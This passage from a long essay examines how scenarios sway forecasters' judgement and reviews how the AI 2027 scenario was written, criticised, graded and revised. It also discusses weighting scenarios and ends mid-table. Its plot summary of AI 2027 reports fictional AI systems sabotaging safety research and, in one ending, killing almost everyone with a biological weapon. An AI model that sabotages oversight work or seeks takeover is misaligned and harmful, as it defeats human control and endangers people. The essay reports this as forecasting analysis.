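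A single scenario can also influence experienced people. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports on workshops at American transport agencies. At one, held at an ocean port, shipping and planning experts first said which of 15 investments the port should make over the next 30 years. Each expert then spent a morning on one of several scenarios and answered the same questions again.

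Of the 404 pairs of answers, 288 changed. When an investment had proved useful in an expert's scenario, 63% of the changed answers became more favourable to it, compared with 47% for all investments. When it had proved wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. The study may overstate the scenario's influence, because the same experts judged which investments were useful in their scenario and no control group spent the morning doing something else. Experts who had been certain of an answer beforehand changed it about half as often as the average.

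### Splitting a future into parts

Tversky and Koehler (1994) offered a more general explanation in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A against B is then:

support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

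People tend to give a description a higher total probability when it is split into parts, because each part reminds them of something that the general description did not. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73%. The correct figure was 92%, so the split made the estimate more accurate. Splitting unnatural deaths into separate causes raised that estimate from 32% to 53%, when the correct figure was 8%.

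Under the formula, the probabilities for a set of scenarios can also add up to more than 100%. Suppose an official has four scenarios, each with a support of 1. When she judges one, she lumps the other three together as "everything else", which brings less to mind and so has a support of 2 instead of 3. She gives the scenario she is judging a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33%. If she does this for all four, her total will be 133%.

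Philip Tetlock saw larger totals than this among professionals when he put some of the experts from his long forecasting study through scenario exercises, including one on whether Canada would break up. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes the study, in which 284 experts made more than 82,000 forecasts. "Foxes", who combine many ideas, were usually more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big theory.

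The experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, which added up to 100%. They then worked through more specific possibilities, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, their probabilities then added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, note that Tetlock could push the totals of more foxes than hedgehogs past 100%. Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), says that foxes who specialised in the subject did worst. They could probably think of more ways for each future to come about, while hedgehogs dismissed possibilities that didn't fit their theory.

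Caplan also points out that the exercise led experts to assign higher probabilities to events that did not happen. This is weaker evidence against the exercise than it sounds, at least for Canada, because Quebec's 1995 independence referendum failed by only about one percentage point. An expert who came to think a break-up more likely may have judged the risk better than one who didn't. The totals are harder to defend, because no outcome could justify probabilities that add up to 158%.

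Scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100% does not fully correct the bias. When Tetlock's foxes adjusted their answers in this way, they did not return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. The ministry's officials first gave the takeover of AI research 30% and their other three scenarios 70% between them. Suppose they split the takeover into three routes, because it interests them most, and give the routes 20%, 15% and 12%. The takeover rises to 47% and the total to 117%. Dividing everything by 1.17 restores the total to 100% but leaves the takeover at 40%, ten percentage points higher than before, because the officials spent more time on it. If they had split every scenario equally finely, and each had grown by the same proportion, the division would have returned the takeover to 30%.

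### Hope, fear and reputation

Psychologists have had less success showing that people believe what they want to believe. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed the experiments in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*. In the classic experiment, people see how many cards in a deck are marked, learn that they will win or lose something if the next card is marked, and then predict whether it will be. They predict a marked card more often when it would win them something. When researchers ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, the effect is much weaker and often absent. If this also applies to scenarios, an official who has to say which one will happen is more likely to be swayed by her hopes than one who has to give a probability for each.

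Outside the laboratory, hope and expectation seem strongly linked. Voters tend to expect their own candidate to win, and sports fans their own team. But people who support a candidate also talk to other supporters and read friendlier news, so they may be drawing fair conclusions from unbalanced information. Expectation can also lead to hope. An investor who expects rapid progress in AI buys shares in chip makers, which gives her a reason to hope for it. It would be wrong to discount her optimism as wishful thinking, because it led her to buy the shares.

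Fear, like hope, can make a scenario seem more likely than it is. Vosgerau (2010), in *How Prevalent Is Wishful Thinking?*, found that people with something at stake gave higher probabilities both to outcomes they wanted and to outcomes they dreaded. He suggested that having a stake agitates people, and that they mistake this agitation for a sign that the event is likely. A safety researcher who fears an AI takeover and an investor who hopes to profit from AI may therefore overestimate the likelihood of those outcomes for much the same reason.

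She may also be letting the severity of an outcome raise her estimate of its likelihood, when it should affect only how much she prepares for it. A ministry can reasonably spend more on preparing for a disaster with a 5% chance than for a nuisance with a 50% chance. It makes a mistake only if it reports the 5% as 30% to justify the spending. Some of Tetlock's experts defended failed predictions as "the right mistake", arguing that it is better to be safe than sorry. He adjusted his scoring to allow for this, and the hedgehogs still scored worse than the foxes.

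Forecasters who publish a prediction put their reputations at stake, whether they welcome or dread the outcome. Tetlock compared how far experts changed their minds after a surprise with how far they should have, given the probabilities they had stated earlier. Collins reports that foxes moved 59% as far as they should have and hedgehogs only 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. If a forecaster should have gone from 60% to 30%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 42% and a typical hedgehog at about 54%.

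Forecasters whose predictions had failed often said that the event had almost happened or was still to come. They rarely accepted the same excuse from rivals. Many also remembered giving the actual outcomes higher probabilities than they had, which makes it hard to learn from a mistake.

A published forecast at least prevents that error of memory, and its author can still change his mind. Several of the people behind *AI 2027* had moved their dates later by January 2026, even though critics were sure to notice, and Lifland's group brought its forecasts forward again in November.

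### Reading the news to fit a story

Once someone has settled on a scenario, she tends to read new evidence in its favour. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. Both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing, whichever research method the experimenters had assigned to it. Afterwards, both sides also said they held their original view more strongly. Later researchers who measured attitudes directly, instead of asking people how much they had changed, found less of this polarisation.

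News about AI companies is easy to read in such ways. In the earlier example from October 2026, reporters corrected the figure for OpenAI's annualized revenue from $70 billion to $50 billion. Two officials might read the same article, one favouring the scenario in which AI takes over research and the other favouring a stall caused by a loss of investors' money.

The official who expects a takeover notes that only the accounting has changed and that sales are still growing three- to fourfold a year. She adds that a company this close to automating research has little reason to chase customers. The official who expects a stall notes that AI shares fell on the news. He adds that companies choose flattering figures when the accurate ones are disappointing. Each has a reasonable point, and each counts the article as support for the scenario they expect.

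Suppose the article was about equally likely in both scenarios, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1, but each official treats it as 1.5 times as likely in the scenario they prefer. One such misreading has a small effect. But if both officials start by giving each scenario a 50% chance and misread the same six articles this way, each official's odds on the preferred scenario rise by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11. She is then 92% confident of the takeover and he is 92% confident of the stall, though the articles should have barely moved either of them.

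One check is to ask what each official would have said if the correction had gone the other way. If reporters had found that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion higher than people thought, she would have cited it as evidence of demand for powerful AI, and he might have called it a sign that a bubble had peaked. If a person could have used either version to support their view, neither should change their mind.

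It can be reasonable to trust a report less because it conflicts with what one already believes. An official with good evidence of steady AI progress can use that evidence to doubt an anonymous post that says all progress has stopped. But she can't then count the post as further evidence of steady progress, because she would be using her earlier evidence twice.

### When scenarios improve judgement

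Wicke and colleagues review two studies, published in 2014 and 2016, which found that people trained in scenarios made significantly more accurate forecasts. The studies came from research on a large forecasting tournament on world politics, in which organisers trained some participants in either scenarios or probability. The training took less than an hour a year, according to Collins in *Better forecasting*.

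This seems to contradict Tetlock's exercises, although he worked on both studies. The difference is probably that the training taught people to imagine new futures but also warned them against predicting too much change and giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. It therefore corrected for the main fault found in the Canadian exercise. The studies support combining scenarios with rules about probability, but provide much less evidence about writing stories alone.

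The evidence on whether using scenarios makes people more confident is mixed. Phadnis and colleagues found only two earlier experiments, both with students. In one, business students widened the ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In the other, psychology students became more confident. At the ocean port, where experts worked through several scenarios in a day, average confidence in their recommendations was 81.1% before and 81.4% afterwards. About 70% of the individual judgements had changed, but the increases and decreases in confidence nearly cancelled out.

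So scenarios do not always make people more confident. But the port's experts stated how confident they were in recommendations about roads, railways and docks, not in the scenarios. Someone could come to believe strongly in one future and still be just as unsure whether to build a railway.

The most encouraging result came from a third workshop, at a federal transport agency. Before the workshop, 65% of the experts' recommendations were for the least flexible way of investing, which committed money to specific projects. After the experts had compared several scenarios, this fell to 50%, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. There was no control group, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the scenarios and how much from a day's discussion with colleagues. Still, the result suggests that people who compare several futures become more willing to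 keep their options open, even if their confidence stays the same.

However, using several scenarios can also create bias. Wicke and colleagues cite research in which adding a second scenario pushed forecasts too far in the opposite direction from the first. If the minister hears about a takeover and then about a stall, she may give the stall too much weight.

### When one story can stand for many

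People who write detailed scenarios often respond to the calculation that eight steps are unlikely to all happen by saying that they never expected every detail to come true. They wrote one story to represent a family of similar futures, and some future in that family is much more likely than the exact story. This is a fair defence if the details can change without affecting the conclusion.

If three of the steps in the eight-step story, such as which company gets there first, make no difference to whether AI takes over research, the story needs only the other five to reach that ending. The chance that all five happen is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33%, about twice the chance of the full story. There may also be other routes to the same ending, which would raise the figure further. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can be useful for setting bounds on a probability. For example, an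 official who believes that the full story has a 17% chance must give its ending at least 17%.

The defence fails when the reader's decision depends on a detail. Suppose one of the three "unimportant" steps is that foreign suppliers go on selling the best chips to the ministry. The ministry's computing centre needs this step, even though the takeover of research could happen in another country without it. The officials should therefore use the family with six necessary steps, which has a 26% chance. Using the 33% figure would make the centre look like a safer investment than it is.

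It also fails when an author decides only afterwards which futures belong to the family. If he can include any future in which AI becomes important, he can always say his story was roughly right, much as Tetlock's experts could always say that their predictions had almost come true. He can avoid this by stating in advance which events are essential, how probable it is that they all happen, and what outcome would count as a failure.

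The defence often fails for dates, as the dispute over the year in the title of *AI 2027* suggests. A story in which AI takes over research in 2028 can stand for similar stories set in 2030 or 2033 if the reader wants to know what kinds of problems to expect. But an official deciding whether a computing centre opening in 2029 will be too late needs the date itself, so she can't treat the three stories as interchangeable.

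## AI 2027: how one dated story was written, read and checked

### The 2021 story

Daniel Kokotajlo had published a dated story about AI before he led the work on *AI 2027*. His August 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, described AI year by year and stopped at 2026, although his median date for AGI was then about 2029, according to the AI Futures Project's list of his past forecasts.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) credit the earlier story with correctly predicting four developments more than a year before ChatGPT: models that reason in writing before they answer, the use of more computing power for each answer, sweeping controls on exports of AI chips, and training runs that cost $100 million.

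Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, listed some errors in Kokotajlo's earlier predictions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He had expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in late 2022. He had also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

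Chip controls are on both lists because Kokotajlo predicted them but dated them more than a year too late. A company that sold chips to China would have needed the right date. Both favourable reviews come from people launching a sequel, and nobody has compiled the 2021 stories that failed. Kokotajlo's record was a good reason to read his next story carefully, but a weaker reason to trust its dates.

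### How the team wrote AI 2027

Eli Lifland told AXRP that he wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined them in mid-2024. Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the whole story and started again. Their listed sources include trend extrapolations, about 25 role-play exercises, comments from more than 100 people and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI. They call the result their "best guess" and say their goal is predictive accuracy, but they also describe the story as one of many possible futures.

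The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In early 2027 its AI comes close to automating all coding, and China steals the model. AI then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows within about a year. Staff notice signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research, and someone who has resigned leaks the evidence to the New York Times. A committee of officials and company managers then votes on whether to slow down.

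In the "race" ending, the company carries on. AI systems run a fast-growing economy of robots and factories, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months moving to a safer design, which works, although nobody could have been sure it would.

The team wrote the race ending first and considers it more likely than the slowdown ending, which they prefer. Lifland said the slowdown ending shows what success might require, and that the team also worried a single ending would make them look too confident. They tried for some time to write a better slowdown, in which companies had much longer to solve the safety problems, but they couldn't make the international politics believable.

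Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI systems would develop the particular goals they have in the story. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and says many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story.

He also described a problem with choosing the most likely event at every point. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely event will leave it out every time, yet over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 the chance of at least one such event is 63%. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more extraordinary events, though critics would have attacked whichever ones it chose.

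### Why the authors chose 2027

When drafting began, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of AGI was 2027. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, which require noticing mistakes and changing course. Companies had done little training on such tasks, and he thought a few more tenfold increases might be enough. He also knew of no benchmark on which AI would still have room to improve after 2027.

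By April 2025 Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of AGI had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was about 2031, so both put the chance of AGI arriving by the date in the story below 50%. The team still kept 2027. Lifland said that moving the events to 2028 or 2029, or changing their speed, would have been "a pretty large amount of work". Nearly everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

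### What the critics said

Max Harms agreed with much of the story. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, he gave 2028 as the most likely year for humans to lose control. But he thought the story was unrealistically smooth. Writing down the most plausible next step leads to the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take because the plan contains no mishaps. A war, a trade dispute or a strict new law can delay AI by more than a lucky discovery can speed it up. Harms therefore thought the single most likely story ended in 2027, while the median was around 2030 or 2031.

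In an invented example, a story has five stages, each with a 60% chance of taking four months and a 40% chance of taking twelve. A writer who picks the likelier duration for each stage gets a 20-month story, but all five stages go that quickly only 8% of the time. The most likely total is 36 months, with two slow stages, and this is also the median.

This criticism better explains why the story runs smoothly than why it arrives at 2027. The team took the year from Kokotajlo's overall judgement and wrote the stages to fit, rather than adding up the stages to get the year.

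In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model that accompanied the story. The model tracked AI's time horizon, meaning the length of coding task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. It gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an endless series of doublings takes:

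4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whether AI starts with tasks that take people 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, rather than 10%, it would take 90 months. The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, and titotal objected that the team had fixed it without allowing for any uncertainty. He also found that a graph the team had shared widely did not come from their model.

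Lifland told AXRP that several of titotal's points were right and that the team had changed the model in response, but he rejected the view that such forecasting has little value. He defends the general shape of the curve, arguing that if AI eventually outperforms the best people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some point, which steady doubling would never achieve. But he concedes that it is very hard to say how sharply the curve should bend. In July 2025 his median forecast for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

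The critique weakened the published case for 2027, but the timelines model had not produced that date, and readers who trusted it because they thought a detailed model had were mistaken. Lifland said the team put its forecasts of computing power straight into the story, whereas the timelines model came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning.

Other readers asked why people with median forecasts of 2028 and 2031 had put 2027 in the title. The authors replied that 2027 was among the most likely years, that people needed to know AGI could come quickly, and that they had stated their uncertainty. They had, and Alexander's launch post was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the clearest explanation dates from 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, when a note in the foreword said that 2027 was the most likely year and that the medians were later. Harms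 had predicted that people would look back and call the story too fast, and he wished the authors had warned of this more visibly than in a footnote.

The reply that an early case is worth showing makes sense if the story is a warning. A safety official might reasonably rehearse for a flood that she thinks has a 20% chance of happening. But the reply fits less well with the foreword to AI 2027, which presented the story as a best guess and gave accuracy as the goal. A team that wants to warn people about an early date can say in the title or first line how likely it thinks that date is.

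### A delay in the headlines

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI 2027 team had pushed back its forecast. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project replied that nobody on the team had been confident about 2027. The newspapers had compared the old most likely year with newer figures of other kinds. They had also attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast from the group's website that used Lifland's more cautious estimates. The site identified the estimates as Lifland's, but the group changed the default to Kokotajlo's to prevent further confusion.

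eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* also treated the later dates as time gained. It quoted Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk, who said that a scenario like *AI 2027* would need systems with far more practical skills.

The medians had in fact moved later, as the reporters said. Longer records put the change in proportion, though the oldest figures use slightly different definitions of AGI:

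| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024, as drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Between 2021 and publication, Lifland moved his median 29 years earlier. The delay later reported in the news was about four years for Lifland and less than three for Kokotajlo. Lifland told AXRP that the year each of them thought most likely had moved even less and was still around 2028 or 2029.

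Kokotajlo reversed about half of the delay to his forecast within three months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI counts as an automated coder when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

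One reason was new test results, which led Kokotajlo to think that AI's time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate. So perhaps a third of his revision came from changing his mind about how good AI has to be, and the rest mostly from evidence that it was improving faster.

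### Measuring the pace of events against the story

The group also uses the story to measure progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares each numerical prediction with what happened and gives it a pace. A pace of 1 means events are moving as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, in the story, AI's best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, or about a fifth of the predicted 13.

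Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the story's pace. In the story, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The 65% comes from averaging whole categories of prediction, which they think is the better method. The median of the individual predictions is 84%, and at that pace the simple calculation puts superintelligence in mid-2028, a year earlier.

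The measured pace of progress also depends on which projection the authors compare events with. AI's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from their April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph they had first published. They had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, so by the end of that year the speedup had only reached about the level they had assumed at the beginning.

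By July 2026 their preliminary figure had risen to 75%, and in August they put the range at 70–90%. These figures are useful for judging the predictions that have come due. They are much less useful for predicting the rest of the story, because the pace so far can show when later events will happen only if the world keeps following the scenario. If it doesn't, those events may never happen, rather than just happen late.

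Someone who expects AI to stall after mastering coding could have predicted the results of 2025 equally well, just as the ministry's two advisers agreed about next year's coding score but disagreed about 2029. The measured pace of 65% is therefore almost no evidence against a stall, although the date calculated for superintelligence depends on there being no stall.

### Hits and misses

The table combines the February grading with the group's later assessments, up to August 2026.

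| In the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI agents appear in mid-2025, impressive but unreliable and not widely used | Much as described |
| The leading company has annualized revenue of $18 billion by the end of 2025 | OpenAI had about $20 billion |
| Companies reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October |
| AI scores 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
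| Other companies are three to nine months behind the leader | Top American companies are nought to two months apart |
| China brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| Public concern rises, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem by October 2027 | The survey measure had hardly moved |

The authors called their forecast of public concern about AI their biggest error, though they wondered whether they had picked a poor measure. People can talk about AI constantly and still name the cost of living when a pollster asks for the most important problem.

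Harms had doubted several of these predictions. He expected the leading American companies to stay close together, and thought China would be content to follow a little way behind. He was also wary of any account in which a whole country suddenly "wakes up", because opinions usually change gradually. He agreed with AI 2027 about where AI was heading, but he judged the politics better. The ministry could therefore learn from critics who share a scenario's conclusion as well as those who reject it.

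The wrong predictions also affect the plot. In the story, the committee votes under pressure from a Chinese project that is only a few months behind because it stole OpenBrain's model. If China never centralizes its work, some of that pressure disappears. But American companies are more closely matched than in the story, and each could cite the others as a reason not to slow down, so removing the Chinese project would not necessarily make the story safer.

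### Back to 2027

In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues decided that the year in the title was probably right after all. They forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

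In one method, the group kept only the existing model's simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration it had inferred from METR's report. In the median of these futures, the superhuman researcher arrived in February 2027. But fewer than 4% of the simulations had matched, even with Kokotajlo's estimates, so this date rests on a small share of the output of a model that had just failed. The group looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion. Its simpler extrapolations, which do not need the model, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

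The new measurement also made events appear ahead of the story rather than behind it. In February, AI's effect on research speed was one of the measures furthest behind. In November, the group used a measure of the same kind to conclude that events were five months ahead. Earlier and later forecasts are also hard to compare, because the group decided only in the summer of 2026 that its dates should always assume no deliberate slowdown. Its earlier documents implied that forecasts allowed for one, but some of the authors had assumed they didn't.

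Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people have changed their minds too quickly. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, but raised several objections after more thought:

- METR studied the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from an AI that does AI research to one that outperforms experts in every field, and the report has no evidence about that.
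- A company whose researchers become more productive will sensibly give them more computing power for experiments, and this may explain much of the acceleration.
- If AI really made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. Tadepalli suspects that few people there would agree.

On the last point he cites an OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the newest AI. He calculates from this that researchers work only about 1.3 times faster. However, OpenAI asked people to compare the newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so the full effect is probably larger. His first objection is the strongest, because it holds even if METR's figures are exactly right.

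Tadepalli is a careful critic, but he also shortens the group's uncertain forecast into a flat prediction of superintelligence in 2027. The 35–65% range is close to even odds, and it refers to AI that is better than top experts. Lifland uses "superintelligence" for something more advanced, at least twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the typical one.

Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He accepts that timelines should be shorter but worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

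### Taking the scenario for a forecast

AI 2027 encouraged this mistake to some extent. It described one path in detail, and a detailed path is less likely than the outcome it leads to, which the conjunction fallacy makes readers forget. The team called the story a best guess, and kept its date partly because changing it would have been too much work. When they later divided the story's time spans by 65%, they were using it as a timetable. But they also published their errors and moved their forecasts both earlier and later, so it is hard to argue that they were simply defending a favourite story.

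Many readers took the year in the title as the main claim. Lifland told AXRP that the title had made people focus on timelines more than the team expected. The team had offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, and he was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. People put much more effort into arguing about the date of one future than into describing others. Reporters who treated the story as a prophecy saw an ordinary revision as a retraction.

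The group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, has a different purpose. While the team was still writing it, Lifland described it as partly a recommendation, in which the American government acts as the team hopes it will. The year in the title is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive, which Lifland expected by default in roughly 2030, ten years earlier.

The end of 2027 will test *AI 2027* less decisively than the title suggests. Suppose the official had trusted two forecasters equally in April 2025. One, with a median of 2028, gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the other gave it 5%. If AGI arrives by then, the likelihood ratio is 8, and she should be 89% confident that the first forecaster understood AI better. If it does not, the ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or 0.63, and her confidence in the first should fall only from 50% to 39%.

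The November forecast is a harder test for the authors. If one of them gives the superhuman researcher a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and a sceptic gives it 5%, an official who thought each equally likely to be right would lower their confidence in the author from 50% to 24% after a year without one. But the forecast and this calculation assume nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments or companies do so in early 2027, as the authors want, not having a superhuman researcher that December will be very weak evidence against them.

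## How to weigh the scenarios against each other

Kokotajlo and his co-authors published their probabilities, although many readers of *AI 2027* missed them. Other scenario writers decline on principle to say how likely their scenarios are, so their readers have to guess.

### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

The Government Office for Science does not include likelihood in its 2026 scenarios. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which people do not know even the range of possible outcomes and cannot resolve the uncertainty by collecting data or calculating probabilities. The scenarios also overlap. The office expects the real future to contain elements of all five or to move from one to another, so assigning them percentages that add up to 100% would not mean much.

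Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for practical reasons. They advise planners to focus on scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and haven't been adequately prepared for, rather than argue over precise probabilities. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening also does little to help an official judge whether her own decision would change that chance.

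The economist George Shackle rejected probability for such purposes altogether. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* explains that Shackle was concerned with decisions that change the circumstances in which people make them, so nobody can repeat them and count the results. A choice between weapons systems is an example, because the enemy responds with new weapons. Shackle suggested asking how surprised one would be by an outcome, on a scale from zero, for no surprise, up to complete astonishment. Several outcomes can score zero at once. If someone later thinks of another outcome, the old scores can stay as they are, whereas giving it a probability would mean lowering the others.

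Shackle's question may help widen people's thinking, since the word "surprising" produced much wider ranges than "plausible" in the experiment on house prices and COVID-19 deaths. But a ministry with a fixed budget also has to compare its scenarios. If neither a stall nor a take-off would surprise the officials at all, they can't tell from their scores whether one is twice or ten times as likely as the other.

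The main argument for giving probabilities is that readers will supply their own if the writers don't. Someone who treats the five British scenarios as equally likely gives each of them 20%. Two describe slower progress, two describe continued progress and one describes a take-off, so he gives those three paths 40%, 40% and 20%. These figures depend only on how many scenarios the office wrote about each path. Other readers will look for hints, and might notice that the office expects global competition to continue, yet gives Augmented Growth the highest possible score for cooperation. They might conclude that the office thinks this scenario less likely than some of the others.

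The advice from Sarma's group also depends on some idea of likelihood. Without one, planners would have no reason to put preparing for a war over Taiwan ahead of preparing for an asteroid strike, so "plausible" serves as a rough minimum probability. The group also accepts that some inputs to forecasts, such as trends in computing power, have predictive value. Much of the dispute is therefore about precision. An official may not know whether the chance of a take-off is 12% or 18%, but she can still be fairly confident that it is nearer 15% than 1% or 80%.

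### The precedent from climate research

Climate researchers have also argued about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions without saying how likely any of them was. Its next assessment projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the climatologist Stephen Schneider complained that policy analysts needed probabilities to judge how serious the danger was, and would have to work out their own if none were given.

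Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probability in the natural sciences rests on repeated observation, while future emissions depend on social choices that nobody can repeat. Their argument, which is close to Shackle's view, is a good reason to call any such probabilities subjective, but it does not resolve Schneider's worry about what readers do without them.

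Something like what he feared happened with RCP8.5, a later scenario that researchers designed to explore very high emissions. Many later studies treated it as "business as usual", the future to expect without new climate policies. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that it required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which is more than some estimates of recoverable coal. They thought existing policies pointed to about 3 °C of warming, compared with nearly 5 °C under RCP8.5. They asked researchers who used RCP8.5 to label it clearly as an unlikely worst case.

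Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied that the pathway was still useful for planning to mid-century, and that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of it. Both sides can be right, because a scenario can match 15 years of emissions and still be unlikely to hold through 2100. Similarly, *AI 2027* could describe 2025 fairly well even if its ending is unlikely.

Hausfather and Peters did not object to studying extreme cases. The ministry can likewise test its plans against a take-off scenario of any probability, as long as nobody mistakes that scenario for the expected future. Even a rough label on the scenario, such as "roughly one chance in seven", would help prevent that mistake.

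### Making the scenarios exclusive

Before the ministry's officials can weigh their scenarios, they have to make sure that no two can come true together. Their original four overlap, because governments might deliberately slow AI down after it has taken over most AI research. The officials could start again from the three paths behind the British scenarios, which differ in what AI can do in 2030:

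- Slow: AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks.
- Continued: AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and outperforms them in certain fields.
- Take-off: AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

If the officials judge all three on 31 December 2030, only one can be true. If AI improves steadily until 2029 and then takes off, that counts as a take-off. A deliberate slowdown counts under whichever level AI has reached by that date. The officials can still write several stories about each path and divide that path's weight among them.

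The three descriptions don't cover every possibility, so the set also needs an entry for "none of these". AI might outperform experts at half of all cognitive tasks, which falls between the second and third descriptions. Or a war might stop chip production and leave only a few military systems running.

They should also decide what to assume about their own government when they set the weights. If they assume it takes no new action, as the British office does, the weights show what they expect to happen without it. Otherwise they may give a future more weight because they intend to bring it about.

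### Choosing the starting weights

The weighing starts with base rates, where any exist. There are no past AI take-offs to count, but the ministry can check how often its own past scenarios missed what happened. Suppose officials reread 20 old strategy papers and find three in which events matched none of the futures described. That would suggest giving "none of these" a probability of about 15%. A rule that simply extended the current trend beat the typical participant in the 2022 forecasting tournament, which is also a reason to favour the continued path.

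For the rest, the officials need people's judgement, preferably from people who disagree. Here they ask two advisers and trust them equally:

| Scenario | First adviser | Second adviser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 15% | 45% | 30% |
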